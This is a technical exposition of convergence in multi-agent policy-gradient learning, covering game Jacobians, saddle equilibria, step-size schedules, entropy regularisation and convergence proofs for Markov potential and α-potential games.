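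Two learners can return to their starting joint policy, unlike a single learner whose every step raises its return, because a step that raises one agent's return may lower the other's. Mazumdar and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty in general-sum games to this difference. To predict what a group of learners will do near a given joint policy, we need to know how the gradient of each agent's return changes when any agent changes its policy.

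### The game Jacobian

As in the work of Mazumdar and colleagues, the agents here lower costs instead of raising returns. Let agent 1 control one number, x₁, and agent 2 another, x₂, with costs

f₁ = (a/2)x₁² + b·x₁x₂

f₂ = (d/2)x₂² + c·x₁x₂

Agent 1's own gradient is ax₁ + bx₂, and agent 2's is cx₁ + dx₂. Both are zero at x₁ = x₂ = 0. The game Jacobian records how each own gradient changes with each parameter:

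| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's gradient** | a | b |
| **Agent 2's gradient** | c | d |

The diagonal entries, a and d, are the curvatures of each agent's cost in its own parameter. The off-diagonal entries describe how strongly a change in one agent's parameter affects the slope of the other agent's cost. In a game with more complicated costs, the same matrix of second derivatives describes small displacements around any point where each agent's gradient in its own parameter is zero.

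Both agents are descending one common function exactly when b = c, which makes the matrix symmetric. The hunters' game has such a function, so it is a mild example.

The point (0, 0) is a strict Nash equilibrium if a and d are both positive, because each agent's cost then has its minimum there when the other agent is held fixed. Whether learners reach it depends on the eigenvalues of the whole matrix. With a common step size η, each update multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue has a positive real part, the point attracts nearby learners for small enough η, but if any has a negative real part, almost every nearby start leads away. For a two-by-two matrix, attraction requires a + d > 0 and ad − bc > 0.

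The Nash test uses only the diagonal, so the tests can disagree in both directions.

| a, b, c, d | Eigenvalues | Nash equilibrium? | Attracts learners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 3 and −1 | Yes | No |
| 2, 3, −1, −1 | 0.5 ± 0.87i | No | Yes |

With a step size of η = 0.1 in the first game, each update shrinks the sum x₁ + x₂ by 30% and enlarges the difference x₁ − x₂ by 10%. Agents that start at x₁ = 0.01 and x₂ = 0 move away from the equilibrium and reach about 0.59 and −0.59 after 50 updates. They converge to the equilibrium only if x₁ and x₂ are exactly equal at the start. Such an equilibrium is called a strict saddle because it attracts along some directions and repels along others.

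Both players benefit from leaving the equilibrium in this game, since their costs fall from 0 to about −0.52. The hunters' mixed equilibrium, where each chooses Stag with probability 3/4, is also a saddle. If both start with a probability of 0.76, Stag is slightly better for each, and they move towards always choosing Stag, whereas from 0.74 they move towards always choosing Hare.

**An attracting point that is not an equilibrium.** In the second game, agent 2's cost at x₁ = 0 is −x₂²/2, so x₂ = 0 maximizes that cost and agent 2 would gain by moving either way. Learning still brings it back because agent 1 reacts. If agent 2 moves to a small positive x₂, agent 1's cost is lowest at x₁ = −1.5x₂, so agent 1 moves in that direction. If agent 1 gets there, agent 2's gradient becomes 1.5x₂ − x₂ = 0.5x₂, which is positive, so agent 2 lowers its cost by reducing x₂ again.

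### What the step size can change

A small step size is necessary for convergence but cannot make a repelling point attract. For an eigenvalue with positive real part, the displacement shrinks only if

η < 2 · (real part of λ) / |λ|²

In the second game this gives η < 1. In the first, the eigenvalue of 3 requires η < 2/3, but the eigenvalue of −1 repels at every positive step size. If the real part is zero, no constant step size works. This case matters in zero-sum games.

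The ratio between the agents' step sizes can also change the outcome. If agent 1 uses η₁ and agent 2 uses η₂, each agent's step size multiplies its row of the matrix, and the condition a + d > 0 becomes aη₁ + dη₂ > 0. In the second game this means η₂ < 2η₁, so the false equilibrium stops attracting the agents once agent 2 learns more than twice as fast as agent 1. Two-timescale learning is based on deliberately unequal speeds. Unequal speeds do not help in the first game, because multiplying the rows by positive numbers cannot change the sign of ad − bc.

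With three agents, unequal step sizes can make learning converge to an equilibrium that it would avoid with equal ones. Let each agent's cost be xᵢ²/2 + 3xᵢxⱼ, where j is the next agent in a circle. The point where all three parameters are zero is a Nash equilibrium, and the Jacobian of the agents' gradients has eigenvalues 4 and −0.5 ± 2.6i there. With a common step size of 0.1, the agents spiral away from this point. With step sizes of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.005, they converge to it from any start.

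This three-agent game contradicts the main theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues for exact gradients. According to the theorem, if every agent's step size is below 1/L, where L bounds the size of the game Jacobian, the starting points from which the agents converge to a strict saddle have measure zero, so a random start has probability zero of being one of them. The paper states this result for agents with different step sizes, and the game satisfies its conditions. The theorem still holds when all agents use the same step size, or when the saddle remains a saddle after each row of the Jacobian is scaled by that agent's step size.

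### Noisy gradients and avoided equilibria

Noise might be expected to help learners into equilibria they would otherwise miss, or out of false ones. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that it does not help with strict saddles. Learners that follow noisy gradients still have probability zero of converging to one, under these assumptions:

- The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance is bounded.
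- It pushes each agent's parameters in every direction by at least some minimum average amount.
- All agents use the same step sizes, which add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The parameters stay bounded.

The second condition rules out noise that keeps the learners on the thin set of paths leading into the saddle. Step sizes proportional to 1/n satisfy the third condition, unlike a constant step size, because they let the learners travel any distance while the accumulated noise stays finite. The boundedness condition is more restrictive than it looks, because if a hunter with a logistic policy settles on Stag, its parameter grows without bound.

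A strict Nash equilibrium with no zero eigenvalue cannot repel learners in every direction. The players' own curvatures, which lie on the diagonal, are positive there, and the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal. At least one eigenvalue therefore has a positive real part, so the equilibrium either attracts learners or is a saddle.

Learners that avoid an equilibrium may not settle anywhere. Any smooth rule of motion can arise from gradient learning in some game, because we can give each agent a loss whose slope in its own parameter equals minus the speed that the rule prescribes for that parameter. Mazumdar and colleagues mention the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a repeating cycle and corresponds to a two-player game, and the chaotic Lorenz system, which corresponds to a three-player game.

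### How often this happens in linear-quadratic games

Mazumdar and colleagues checked whether avoided equilibria occur in linear-quadratic games, a standard model from control engineering. Two controllers act on one system, whose state z is a pair of numbers. The next state is Az plus the effects of the two controllers' inputs, where A is a fixed matrix. Each controller's input is a linear function of the state, so its policy consists of two numbers. Each tries to minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations of the state and squared inputs, and the two controllers use different weights.

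With one controller, policy gradient reliably finds the best policy in this model. To test the case with two controllers, the researchers drew 1,000 random matrices A at each setting of the second controller's cost weights, computed a Nash equilibrium of each game, and checked the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian there. Depending on the weights, up to about 25% of the games had an equilibrium that was a strict saddle, and the share never fell below 5% in the main experiments.

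These percentages describe one narrow family of games, in which the first controller's costs and both controllers' effects on the state were fixed, and the first controller's inputs were penalized only very lightly. In another experiment in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) also varied how the second controller's input affects the state, and found no avoided equilibria. This is hard to reconcile with the 5% minimum, because the range they varied includes the setting used in the main experiments. A game may also have more than one equilibrium, so learners that avoid the computed one may still reach another.

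For two of the games, the 2019 paper shows runs in which both controllers started close to the equilibrium and followed exact gradients with a step size of 0.05. In each game, they moved away from the equilibrium and ended in a cycle around it, and different starts led to the same cycle. Averaging the parameters over time did not recover the equilibrium.

| | Eigenvalues at the equilibrium |
|---|---|
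| Game 1 | 10.88, 2.02, −0.21, −0.06 |
| Game 2 | 9.76, 0.54, −0.01 ± 0.08i |

A smaller step size would only have slowed the drift, because the negative real parts push the learners away from the equilibrium at any step size. In the second game, with a real part of −0.01 and a step size of 0.05, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.05% per update and takes roughly 1,400 updates to double. A short run started near the equilibrium could easily look as if it had converged.

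The agents cycled even though they had only equilibria to converge to, so attracting points that are not equilibria cannot explain these failures. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that in linear-quadratic games, a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium whenever each agent's gradient with respect to its own policy is zero, provided the system stays stable and the starting states vary in every direction. If the second controller's policy is fixed, the first faces an ordinary single-controller problem, where any policy with zero gradient is optimal.

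### Why finite Markov games have no false equilibria

Finite Markov games have the same property when agents adjust their action probabilities directly, because stationary joint policies are then equivalent to Nash equilibria, a fact that Giannou and colleagues use. With one state, Hunter 1's expected return is a straight-line function of p₁, so if the slope is zero, changing p₁ cannot increase the return. With several states, the return is no longer a straight line, but an inequality called gradient dominance still ensures that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy at a stationary point.

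Suppose agent i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep theirs. Its gain is

[1/(1 − γ)] · Σₛ d′(s) · Σₐ πᵢ′(a | s) · Aᵢ(s, a)

Here d′(s) is the discounted share of time spent in state s after the change. Aᵢ(s, a) is the advantage of action a, meaning its own-action value under the old policies minus the average over agent i's old policy. The gain can only grow if we make two replacements:

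1. In each state, replace the average advantage under the new policy with the largest advantage of any action, which is never negative.
2. Replace d′(s) with C · d(s), where d(s) is the share of time under the old policies and C is the largest ratio d′(s)/d(s) over all states.

The right-hand side is now C times the largest first-order improvement from any permitted change in agent i's policy. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) derives this bound for any number of agents with separate rewards. If no permitted change has a positive slope, the right-hand side is zero, so no change of any size can raise agent i's return. When this holds for every agent, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

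C can be infinite if some joint policy never reaches a state, which is why the equivalence requires that every state can occur. A finite C can still be large. If a state takes up 1% of the time now and would take up 50% after a change of policy, C is at least 50, and the change could gain 0.5 even though the first-order improvement is only 0.01. When some states are rarely visited, a small gradient is therefore weak evidence that the policies are near an equilibrium.

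The result does not cover logistic policies or neural networks. Suppose hunter 2 always hunts stag and hunter 1 does so with probability 0.001. Hunter 1's gradient with respect to θ₁ is about 0.001, although always hunting stag would raise its return by almost 1. The gradient with respect to p₁ would be 1.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends gradient dominance to agents whose objectives are not sums of rewards. These objectives depend on how often each state and action occurs. For example, an agent might want to visit all states evenly or match an expert's behaviour. The proof uses concavity to bound the gain from a new policy by the gain in an ordinary decision problem whose rewards are the slopes of the objective, then applies the single-agent inequality to that problem.

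Nash equilibria in these games are therefore exactly the joint policies that stay the same when every agent takes a gradient step and returns to the nearest valid policy. This also gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists. The combined step is a continuous map from the set of joint policies to itself, and because that set is compact and convex, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the map leaves some joint policy unchanged. The proof requires each agent's objective to be jointly concave in all the agents' visit frequencies, which excludes, for example, an objective that multiplies two agents' frequencies.

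Learners may not converge to an equilibrium even when one exists. Barakat and colleagues prove convergence rates only when a single potential function tracks every agent's gains, meaning the agents' interests align. Their algorithm also needs more information than REINFORCE when an agent's objective depends on how often the others visit each state, because the others then have to report their estimated frequencies.

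### Convergence from a nearby start

Since general-sum games allow cycles and several equilibria, Giannou and colleagues study which equilibria attract learners that start close to them. Their basic condition is that the players' own gradients, taken together, point back towards the equilibrium from every nearby joint policy. A stronger version requires the component of the gradients pointing towards the equilibrium to be at least μD, where D is the distance to the equilibrium and μ is a positive constant.

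Deterministic equilibria, where each agent always takes the same action in a given state and would do worse by switching, generally meet the stronger condition. Mixed equilibria of one-state games never do, because an agent that mixes two actions is indifferent between them and has no incentive to return to its original mix if it alone moves away. With several states, the paper leaves open whether a non-deterministic equilibrium can meet the condition and notes that an example is not easy to construct. The results therefore apply mainly to deterministic equilibria.

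For such an equilibrium and any probability below 1, there are starting policies and step sizes from which the learners converge to it with at least that probability. A stronger statement doesn't hold in general, because the learners may start nearer to another equilibrium or to a cycle, and even from a good starting point, a run of unlucky estimates can carry them away. Two hunters who both choose Stag 90% of the time move on average towards always choosing it, but a few rounds in which one of them happens to choose Hare could push both below 75%.

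*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a size for the neighbourhood when gradients are exact, but the estimate is very cautious. For the hunters, with payoffs divided by 4, it guarantees convergence to both always choosing Stag if each starts with a probability of Stag above about 0.998, although any start with both probabilities above 0.75 converges there.

### A schedule for step sizes and exploration

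Giannou and colleagues consider step sizes of the form

γ/(n + m)ᵖ

after n episodes, where γ sets the overall scale and m delays the decrease. In this formula γ is not the discount factor. For agents that use REINFORCE with forced exploration, the exploration rate shrinks as 1/nʳ. Convergence requires r to lie between 1 − p and 2p − 1. The two limits leave room for r only if p is above 2/3.

Setting p = 1 and r = 1/2 gives the best guaranteed rate, a 1/√n decrease in expected squared distance from equilibrium. That rate holds only when the learners stay near the equilibrium and γ is greater than 1/(4μ). If μ = 0.1, for example, γ must be above 2.5. With γ = 1, the guaranteed decrease is only 1/n^0.2, so reducing the squared distance tenfold takes 100,000 times as many episodes instead of 100 times. A large γ also makes the first steps large, but a large m compensates for this.

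The theorem assumes a start near the equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues therefore suggest running with a constant step size for a good part of the training budget and then switching to a decreasing one. A schedule built on this advice could be:

1. For the first half of the episodes, use a step size of 0.01 and an exploration rate of 0.2.
2. From then on, count n from zero and use a step size of 0.01 · 1,000/(n + 1,000) and an exploration rate of 0.2 · √(1,000/(n + 1,000)).

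| Episodes since the switch | Step size | Exploration rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 9,000 | 0.001 | 0.063 |
| 99,000 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

In this schedule γ is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is enough if μ is above 0.025. The exponents come from the theorem, but the starting values are illustrative, and suitable ones depend on the size of the rewards and the length of the episodes. All agents should switch at the same time. The constant phase has no convergence guarantee in general-sum games, so a developer should check that the joint policy has roughly settled before the switch. If the agents are cycling, shrinking their steps will slow them down until they appear to have converged.

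When agents adjust probabilities directly, a step can produce an invalid policy, such as one with a probability above 1. The usual method projects each new policy to the nearest valid one, which discards the part of the step that went too far. This lets an agent reach a deterministic equilibrium exactly, but a single bad estimate can then move it off the equilibrium again.

With lazy projection, the agent keeps a running total of all its gradient steps, including any excess that ordinary projection would discard, and plays the valid policy nearest to that total. Suppose hunter 1's total for Stag has reached 1.8, so it plays Stag with probability 1. A bad step of −0.3 lowers the total to 1.5 and leaves the policy unchanged. Under ordinary projection, the same step would reduce the probability to 0.7.

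With lazy projection, Giannou and colleagues prove that learners starting in a suitable region reach a deterministic equilibrium exactly after finitely many episodes, again with any chosen probability short of 1. This holds even with REINFORCE estimates, although the agents keep exploring, so the actions they play remain slightly random. For step sizes proportional to 1/n^p, the bound on the number of episodes grows as a power of the problem's size, with exponent 1/(1 − p). The exponent is 4 for p = 0.75 and grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the 1/n step sizes above suit this method poorly. A step size proportional to 1/n^0.75 and exploration proportional to 1/n^0.4 satisfy its conditions.

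### Why no schedule works for every game

Better tuning cannot turn these local results into a guarantee for all games. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's adjustment depends only on the current joint policy and that player's own payoffs. Gradient learning with exact gradients is such a rule. The result does not cover methods that search at random until no player is dissatisfied, but these can take a very long time in large games.

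A second limit is that finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard, even for a two-player payoff table. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding one. If independent learners could always reach an equilibrium quickly, simulating them would provide such a method.

One response is to aim for a weaker goal, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint policies in which no agent could do better on average by committing in advance to one policy of its own. If the hunters both choose Stag in half the rounds and both choose Hare in the other half, each averages 3.5. Committing to Stag would give 2 and committing to Hare would give 3, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In one-state games, simple independent methods reach such equilibria on average.

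Markov games are harder because changing a policy also changes which states occur later. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium of a discounted general-sum Markov game if it must output the equilibrium as a polynomial-length list of joint policies. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, under which a standard problem in that class takes exponential time to solve. The result holds even for a central algorithm that knows the whole game.

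The proof turns a payoff table into a Markov game whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the table's size. A short list that is nearly a coarse correlated equilibrium of the Markov game could be used to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table, which the assumption says is impossible in polynomial time. The required accuracy tightens as the game grows, so the theorem does not rule out fast methods for a fixed, rougher accuracy.

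Yorulmaz and colleagues also give an algorithm for independent learners that comes fairly close to this limit. It uses small step sizes for decisions early in an episode and larger ones for later decisions. Early decisions determine which states come later, so changing them slowly gives the later policies time to adapt. For example, with two-step episodes and 1,000 episodes of training, the step size for the second decision is about 19 times the step size for the first.

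With episodes of H steps, the guaranteed error after T episodes shrinks as T^(−3/(3H + 1)). Reducing it tenfold takes about 22 times as many episodes when H is 1 and about 20 billion times as many when H is 10. A discounted game can be cut off once the remaining rewards are small, so the number of episodes needed grows slower than exponentially in the required accuracy. But with a discount factor of 0.95 and a target error of 0.1, the cutoff is 117 steps, so the guarantee has little practical use in that case.

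The algorithm did much better than its bound on four small test games, where the error fell steadily over 1,000 episodes with full feedback. Learning from each agent's own record took 500,000 episodes, and the agents had to hold their policies fixed for 500 episodes at a time to estimate the value of each action. In both cases the guarantee applies to the whole collection of policies used during training, so the final joint policy may still be poor.

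### Entropy regularisation

Another response is to change the objective so that learning converges. Entropy regularisation does this by adding τ times the entropy of each agent's policy to that agent's reward. Entropy measures how random a policy is. For action probabilities π(a), it equals −Σₐ π(a) · log π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Each agent knows its own policy, so it can calculate the gradient of the entropy bonus exactly and add it to its policy gradient estimate.

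The game Jacobian shows why this helps. Adding the penalty (τ/2)xᵢ² to each agent's cost in the two-agent games above adds τ to both diagonal entries, which raises both eigenvalues by τ. In the first game they become 3 + τ and −1 + τ, so the equilibrium that learners avoided attracts them once τ exceeds 1. An entropy bonus similarly adds curvature in each agent's own policy. But these additions also change the game being solved. In the second game, a τ above 1 turns the false equilibrium into a genuine one for the altered costs, although agent 2 could still lower its original cost by moving.

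With an entropy bonus, the resting point is a quantal response equilibrium. In a one-state game, this means each agent chooses every action with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the action's expected reward given the others' policies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove convergence to such an equilibrium in any one-state game with rewards between 0 and 1, however the agents' interests relate. Each update shrinks the distance from equilibrium by at least a constant factor, where distance is measured by how much any agent could still gain in regularised reward by changing its policy.

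The theorem requires τ to be more than twice the total number of actions across all agents. The hunters have four actions between them, so τ must exceed 8. With payoffs divided by 4, Stag is worth p₂ to hunter 1 and Hare is worth 0.75. At τ = 8, both hunters settle at a probability of about 0.49 for Stag, which is close to even. In general, rewards differ by at most 1, so no action can be more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as another. At τ = 8 that factor is 1.13, so although convergence is fast, the resulting policies barely respond to the rewards.

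Sun and colleagues also assume that each agent knows the exact expected reward of every action. They use natural policy gradient, which adjusts the step for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The proof does not cover sampled REINFORCE estimates or games with several states, though the experiments include some Markov games. In random games between three agents with three, four and five actions, learning failed to converge with little or no regularisation and converged steadily when τ was large. The paper's formula for the step size gives a negative value when τ is below 24, so it isn't clear how the runs with little regularisation were set up.

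Some games need much less regularisation. For the hunters, any τ above 0.25 leaves only one quantal response equilibrium, which attracts learners that take small steps. At τ = 0.3, they end up choosing Stag about 10% of the time wherever they start. This is close to the equilibrium in which both hunt hare and earn 3 each. They no longer learn to always choose Stag, which would earn them 4 each.

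## What happens when the agents' interests align

Gradient learning needs no entropy bonus to converge when a single function tracks what every agent gains by changing its own policy. Write Φ(π) for such a function of the joint policy π, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all agents other than i. A game is a Markov potential game if, whenever agent i alone switches from πᵢ to πᵢ′,

Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

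for every agent, every choice of policies and every starting state. The function Φ is the game's potential.

The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward, because their common return then serves as Φ. Rewards can also differ, as long as the gap between an agent's return and Φ depends only on the other agents' policies. The hunters' game is of this kind, with

Φ = 4p₁p₂ − 3p₁ − 3p₂

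Hunter 1's expected return exceeds Φ by 3 + 3p₂, which hunter 1 cannot influence. Hunter 2's exceeds it by 3 + 3p₁.

A quantity that agent i cannot influence has zero derivative with respect to θᵢ, so agent i's own gradient equals the derivative of Φ with respect to θᵢ. For hunter 1, both are p₁(1 − p₁)(4p₂ − 3). Concatenating the agents' own gradients therefore gives the full gradient of Φ. Agents that update at the same time climb Φ just as a single learner would, without exchanging any information. If the steps are small enough, Φ rises at every update until all the own gradients are zero, so the learners cannot cycle. This holds even when the agents use different step sizes, because each agent still moves in a direction that increases Φ.

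### A potential in every state is not enough

Leonardos and colleagues show that a game can have a potential in each state without having one overall. In their example, agent A receives 2 per step in state 0 and agent B receives 2 per step in state 1, whatever actions they choose, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the state changes exactly when the two agents choose different actions. In state 0, A therefore does better by matching B's action, while B does better by differing from A's. For any fixed pair of actions in that state, one agent gains by switching, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium.

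Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium. At a joint policy that maximizes the potential function Φ, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, because its gain would raise Φ above its maximum. Replacing the agents' random policies one at a time with deterministic best replies keeps Φ at its maximum, so the resulting joint policy is a deterministic equilibrium.

A Markov potential game can also contain a state in which the agents play a zero-sum game. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, each agent receives one step later what the other has just received, scaled up to cancel the discount. Both agents get the same discounted total over the two steps, so their interests don't conflict.

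A potential can easily break down over several steps, as an example from traffic shows. Suppose a road takes 10 minutes for one driver and 15 minutes each for two. With two drivers on it, the road adds 10 + 15 = 25 to the potential (here a cost, so drivers lower it). A driver who leaves saves 15 minutes, and the potential also falls by 15. In *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) extend this sum to journeys with several stages, where each driver sees the others' positions. Their argument assumes that one driver's actions don't affect the others' choices, which is wrong if the others react to what they see.

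Suppose driver 2 takes a slow road whenever driver 1 has turned left. Driver 1's turn then changes driver 2's travel time, and therefore the proposed potential, but not driver 1's own travel time. No other potential works either, because a potential requires each driver's policy to have an equal effect on what the other would gain by changing policy. Here, driver 1's policy affects how much driver 2 would gain from dropping this habit, but driver 2's policy has no effect on driver 1's gains. The extension is sound if each driver's choices depend only on that driver's own position.

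A game is always a Markov potential game if every state has a potential and the agents' actions do not affect which states come next.

### The convergence proof

Leonardos and colleagues prove convergence for agents that adjust their action probabilities directly, in five steps.

1. **Combine the updates.** Each agent takes a gradient step and returns to its nearest valid policy. The constraints on one agent's probabilities don't involve anyone else's, so the result is the same as one step on Φ followed by one projection.
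2. **Limit how fast the slope changes.** The gradient of Φ changes by at most β times the distance moved, where β = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³ for n agents with at most A actions each.
3. **Show that Φ rises.** Let g be the distance moved in one update divided by the step size. With a step size of 1/β, the update raises Φ by at least g²/(2β).
4. **Count the large steps.** If Φ can rise by at most Φₘₐₓ in total, no more than 2βΦₘₐₓ/g₀² updates can have a g above any chosen g₀. A longer run must contain an update with a smaller g.
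5. **Turn a small step into a near-equilibrium.** When g is small, no permitted change has a steep slope. Gradient dominance then limits what any agent could gain from a change of any size.

The result is an ε-Nash equilibrium, a joint policy at which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. The number of updates needed is at most

16 · n · γ · A · D² · S · Φₘₐₓ / [(1 − γ)⁵ · ε²]

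where S is the number of states. D is the mismatch coefficient, the largest factor by which any joint policy can raise a state's share of the time above its probability at the start. The formula for β cannot be right when γ is close to zero. It gives β = 0 at γ = 0, although hunter 1's gradient still depends on p₂ in a one-step game.

Ignoring constants, the number of updates is of order 1/ε², or 100 for ε = 0.1. But the constants are so large that the full formula gives about 19 billion updates for two agents with two actions each, one state, γ = 0.95 and Φₘₐₓ = 1.

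With sampled gradients, the number of updates needed rises to the order of 1/ε⁶, or a million for ε = 0.1. Noisy gradient ascent on this kind of function takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates, multiplied by the variance of the gradient estimates. The agents use REINFORCE with forced exploration at a rate of ε², so the variance can be of order 1/ε², which gives the total of 1/ε⁶. Halving ε multiplies the number of updates by 64 with sampled gradients, compared with 4 with exact gradients.

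In practice, learning can be much faster. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents that each choose one of four facilities and earn more in a crowded one. If more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves to a second state where everyone earns much less, and it returns to the first state only when the agents spread out evenly. The theorem allows a step size of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ here. The agents used 10⁻⁴, over 6,000 times as large, and all ten runs reached the same pattern, with four agents in each of the two best facilities. They also converged when each agent had its own random step size, but they no longer converged reliably with a step size of 10⁻³.

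### Which joint policy the guarantee describes

The theorem guarantees that at least one joint policy during the run is an ε-Nash equilibrium (a best-iterate guarantee). The last joint policy may not be one, and the agents may not know which joint policy is.

Suppose both hunters start by choosing Stag with probability p = 0.74. Neither could gain more than 0.03 by switching to Hare, so the starting point already satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.1. Exact gradients then move both towards Hare. When p reaches 3/8, each could gain 0.56 by switching entirely to Hare, and this possible gain then shrinks to zero. Φ rises throughout, even while the distance from equilibrium is growing.

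*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) bounds a more informative quantity, the Nash regret. This is the most that any agent could gain at each update by changing its policy alone, averaged over the run. If the average is ε, at least one joint policy from the run is an ε-Nash equilibrium. At least half are 2ε-Nash equilibria, so a developer who picks one at random has at least an even chance of getting a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

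### Many agents and many states

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions but only 50 individual actions. The exact-gradient bound in *Gradient play in stochastic games* is proportional to the number of states times the total number of individual actions, divided by ε². It therefore grows linearly with the number of agents when each has the same number of actions, as does the bound of Leonardos and colleagues.

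Its sampled version is also of order 1/ε⁶ but uses a different method. Each agent holds its policy fixed while it estimates the rewards and transitions of the single-agent process that the other agents create for it, then calculates its gradient from that model. Each agent needs to observe only the states and its own actions and rewards.

Ding and colleagues remove the explicit dependence on the number of states. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies the update in each state by the share of time spent there, so an agent learns a hundred times more slowly in a state that takes up 1% of the time. Their agents drop this factor and add a multiple of the own-action values directly to the action probabilities. The count is again of order 1/ε², but it contains the fourth power of the mismatch coefficient or of the number of states, whichever is smaller. A mismatch of 10 would contribute a factor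 of 10,000. When all agents share one reward, the count contains only the first power of a modified coefficient, which is never larger than the original.

For games with too many states to list, Ding and colleagues assume that each agent's own-action value is a weighted sum of known features of the state and its action. This is a strong assumption, because the values must have this form under every joint policy the agents might reach. Each agent then learns only the weights, by regression on sampled returns. The regression error enters the Nash regret as a cube root, so reducing its contribution tenfold requires a thousand times as many samples per update. With ε = 0.1, this means about 1,000 samples for each of 100 updates, or 1/ε⁵ = 100,000 in total, constants aside.

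### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient corrects for the very small gradients that logistic policies produce when an action is rare. In each state, it adds η/(1 − γ) times an action's advantage to that action's parameter. In terms of probabilities, the agent multiplies each one by

exp(η · advantage / (1 − γ))

and rescales them so that they add up to 1.

If hunter 2 always chooses Stag and hunter 1 starts out choosing it with probability 0.001, ordinary gradient steps with η = 0.1 take about 10,000 updates to raise hunter 1's probability to 1/2. Natural policy gradient takes about 70, because it raises θ₁ by 0.1 with each update, however rarely hunter 1 chooses Stag.

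Fox and colleagues prove that agents using this method converge to an equilibrium in every Markov potential game. They first show that the agents' separate natural steps again form a single natural step on Φ. The correction uses the average product of each pair of scores. This average is zero for scores from two different agents, because the agents choose independently and each score averages zero, so the correction can be applied to each agent separately. Fox and colleagues then show that Φ never falls if the step size is small enough.

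We still need to show that the agents stop only at equilibria. If hunter 1 always chose Stag and hunter 2 always chose Hare, hunter 1 would gain by switching to Hare. But the update multiplies each probability, so hunter 1's probability of choosing Hare would stay at zero. Learners that start with every probability positive avoid this problem, because an action that stayed better than the rest would keep growing in probability.

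This result covers the last iterate, but it gives no rate and assumes exact advantages. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, cites a later analysis with a rate of order 1/ε for natural policy gradient when the best action is better than the others by a clear margin. Fox and colleagues require a small step size, at most (1 − γ)³/(27n²A²M), where M is another mismatch coefficient, and they note that large steps can cause chaotic behaviour even in one-state potential games.

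| Result | Information | Order | At ε = 0.1 | Joint policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | 1/ε² | 100 | Best of the run |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled gradients | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 | Best of the run |
| Ding and colleagues | Exact values | 1/ε² | 100 | Average over the run |
| Ding and colleagues | Sampled values, known features | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | Average over the run |
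| Fox and colleagues | Exact advantages | No rate | – | Last |

### Games that nearly have a potential

Few real games satisfy the definition exactly. In an α-potential game, when one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, the change in its return may differ from the change in Φ by up to α. This bound must hold for every agent and every possible policy change, and α has the same units as the return.

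Suppose a stag is worth 4.2 to hunter 2 instead of 4. The function

Φ = 4.1p₁p₂ − 3.05p₁ − 2.95p₂

then matches each hunter's gains to within 0.05, so α is 0.05. (In this small game, rescaling hunter 2's payoffs would restore an exact potential, but that isn't possible in general.) The joint policy with the highest Φ is always an α-Nash equilibrium, because a larger gain for any agent would have to raise Φ. Every game with bounded rewards has some finite α. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a constant Φ achieves α = 1/(1 − γ), so a value near that limit says nothing about the game.

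For learners, the error can build up. Etesami splits a joint update into one change per agent, and each change can add an error of up to α. With n agents, the bound on the progress of Φ therefore includes a loss of nα per update. Smaller steps reduce the agents' real gains but not this loss.

In Etesami's algorithm, agents use a form of natural policy gradient that keeps every action's probability above a minimum. When they hold their policies fixed while collecting data, the average possible gain includes a term that shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the length of the run, plus separate terms for α, for bias in the estimated advantages and for how strongly one agent's action affects the next state. When they update after every step of one continuing trajectory, the shrinking term is T^(−2/15), and the extra terms are similar. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shrinking term would fall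 to 0.1 at a T of about 10,000 in the first case and 32 million in the second.

The terms that include α do not shrink with more training. If Φ can be written as the discounted sum of a function of states and actions, α appears in the guarantee only once, as an added term. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed gap then cannot fall below 0.05. These bounds contain no mismatch coefficient, but they assume that play reaches every state within a fixed number of steps with some minimum probability.

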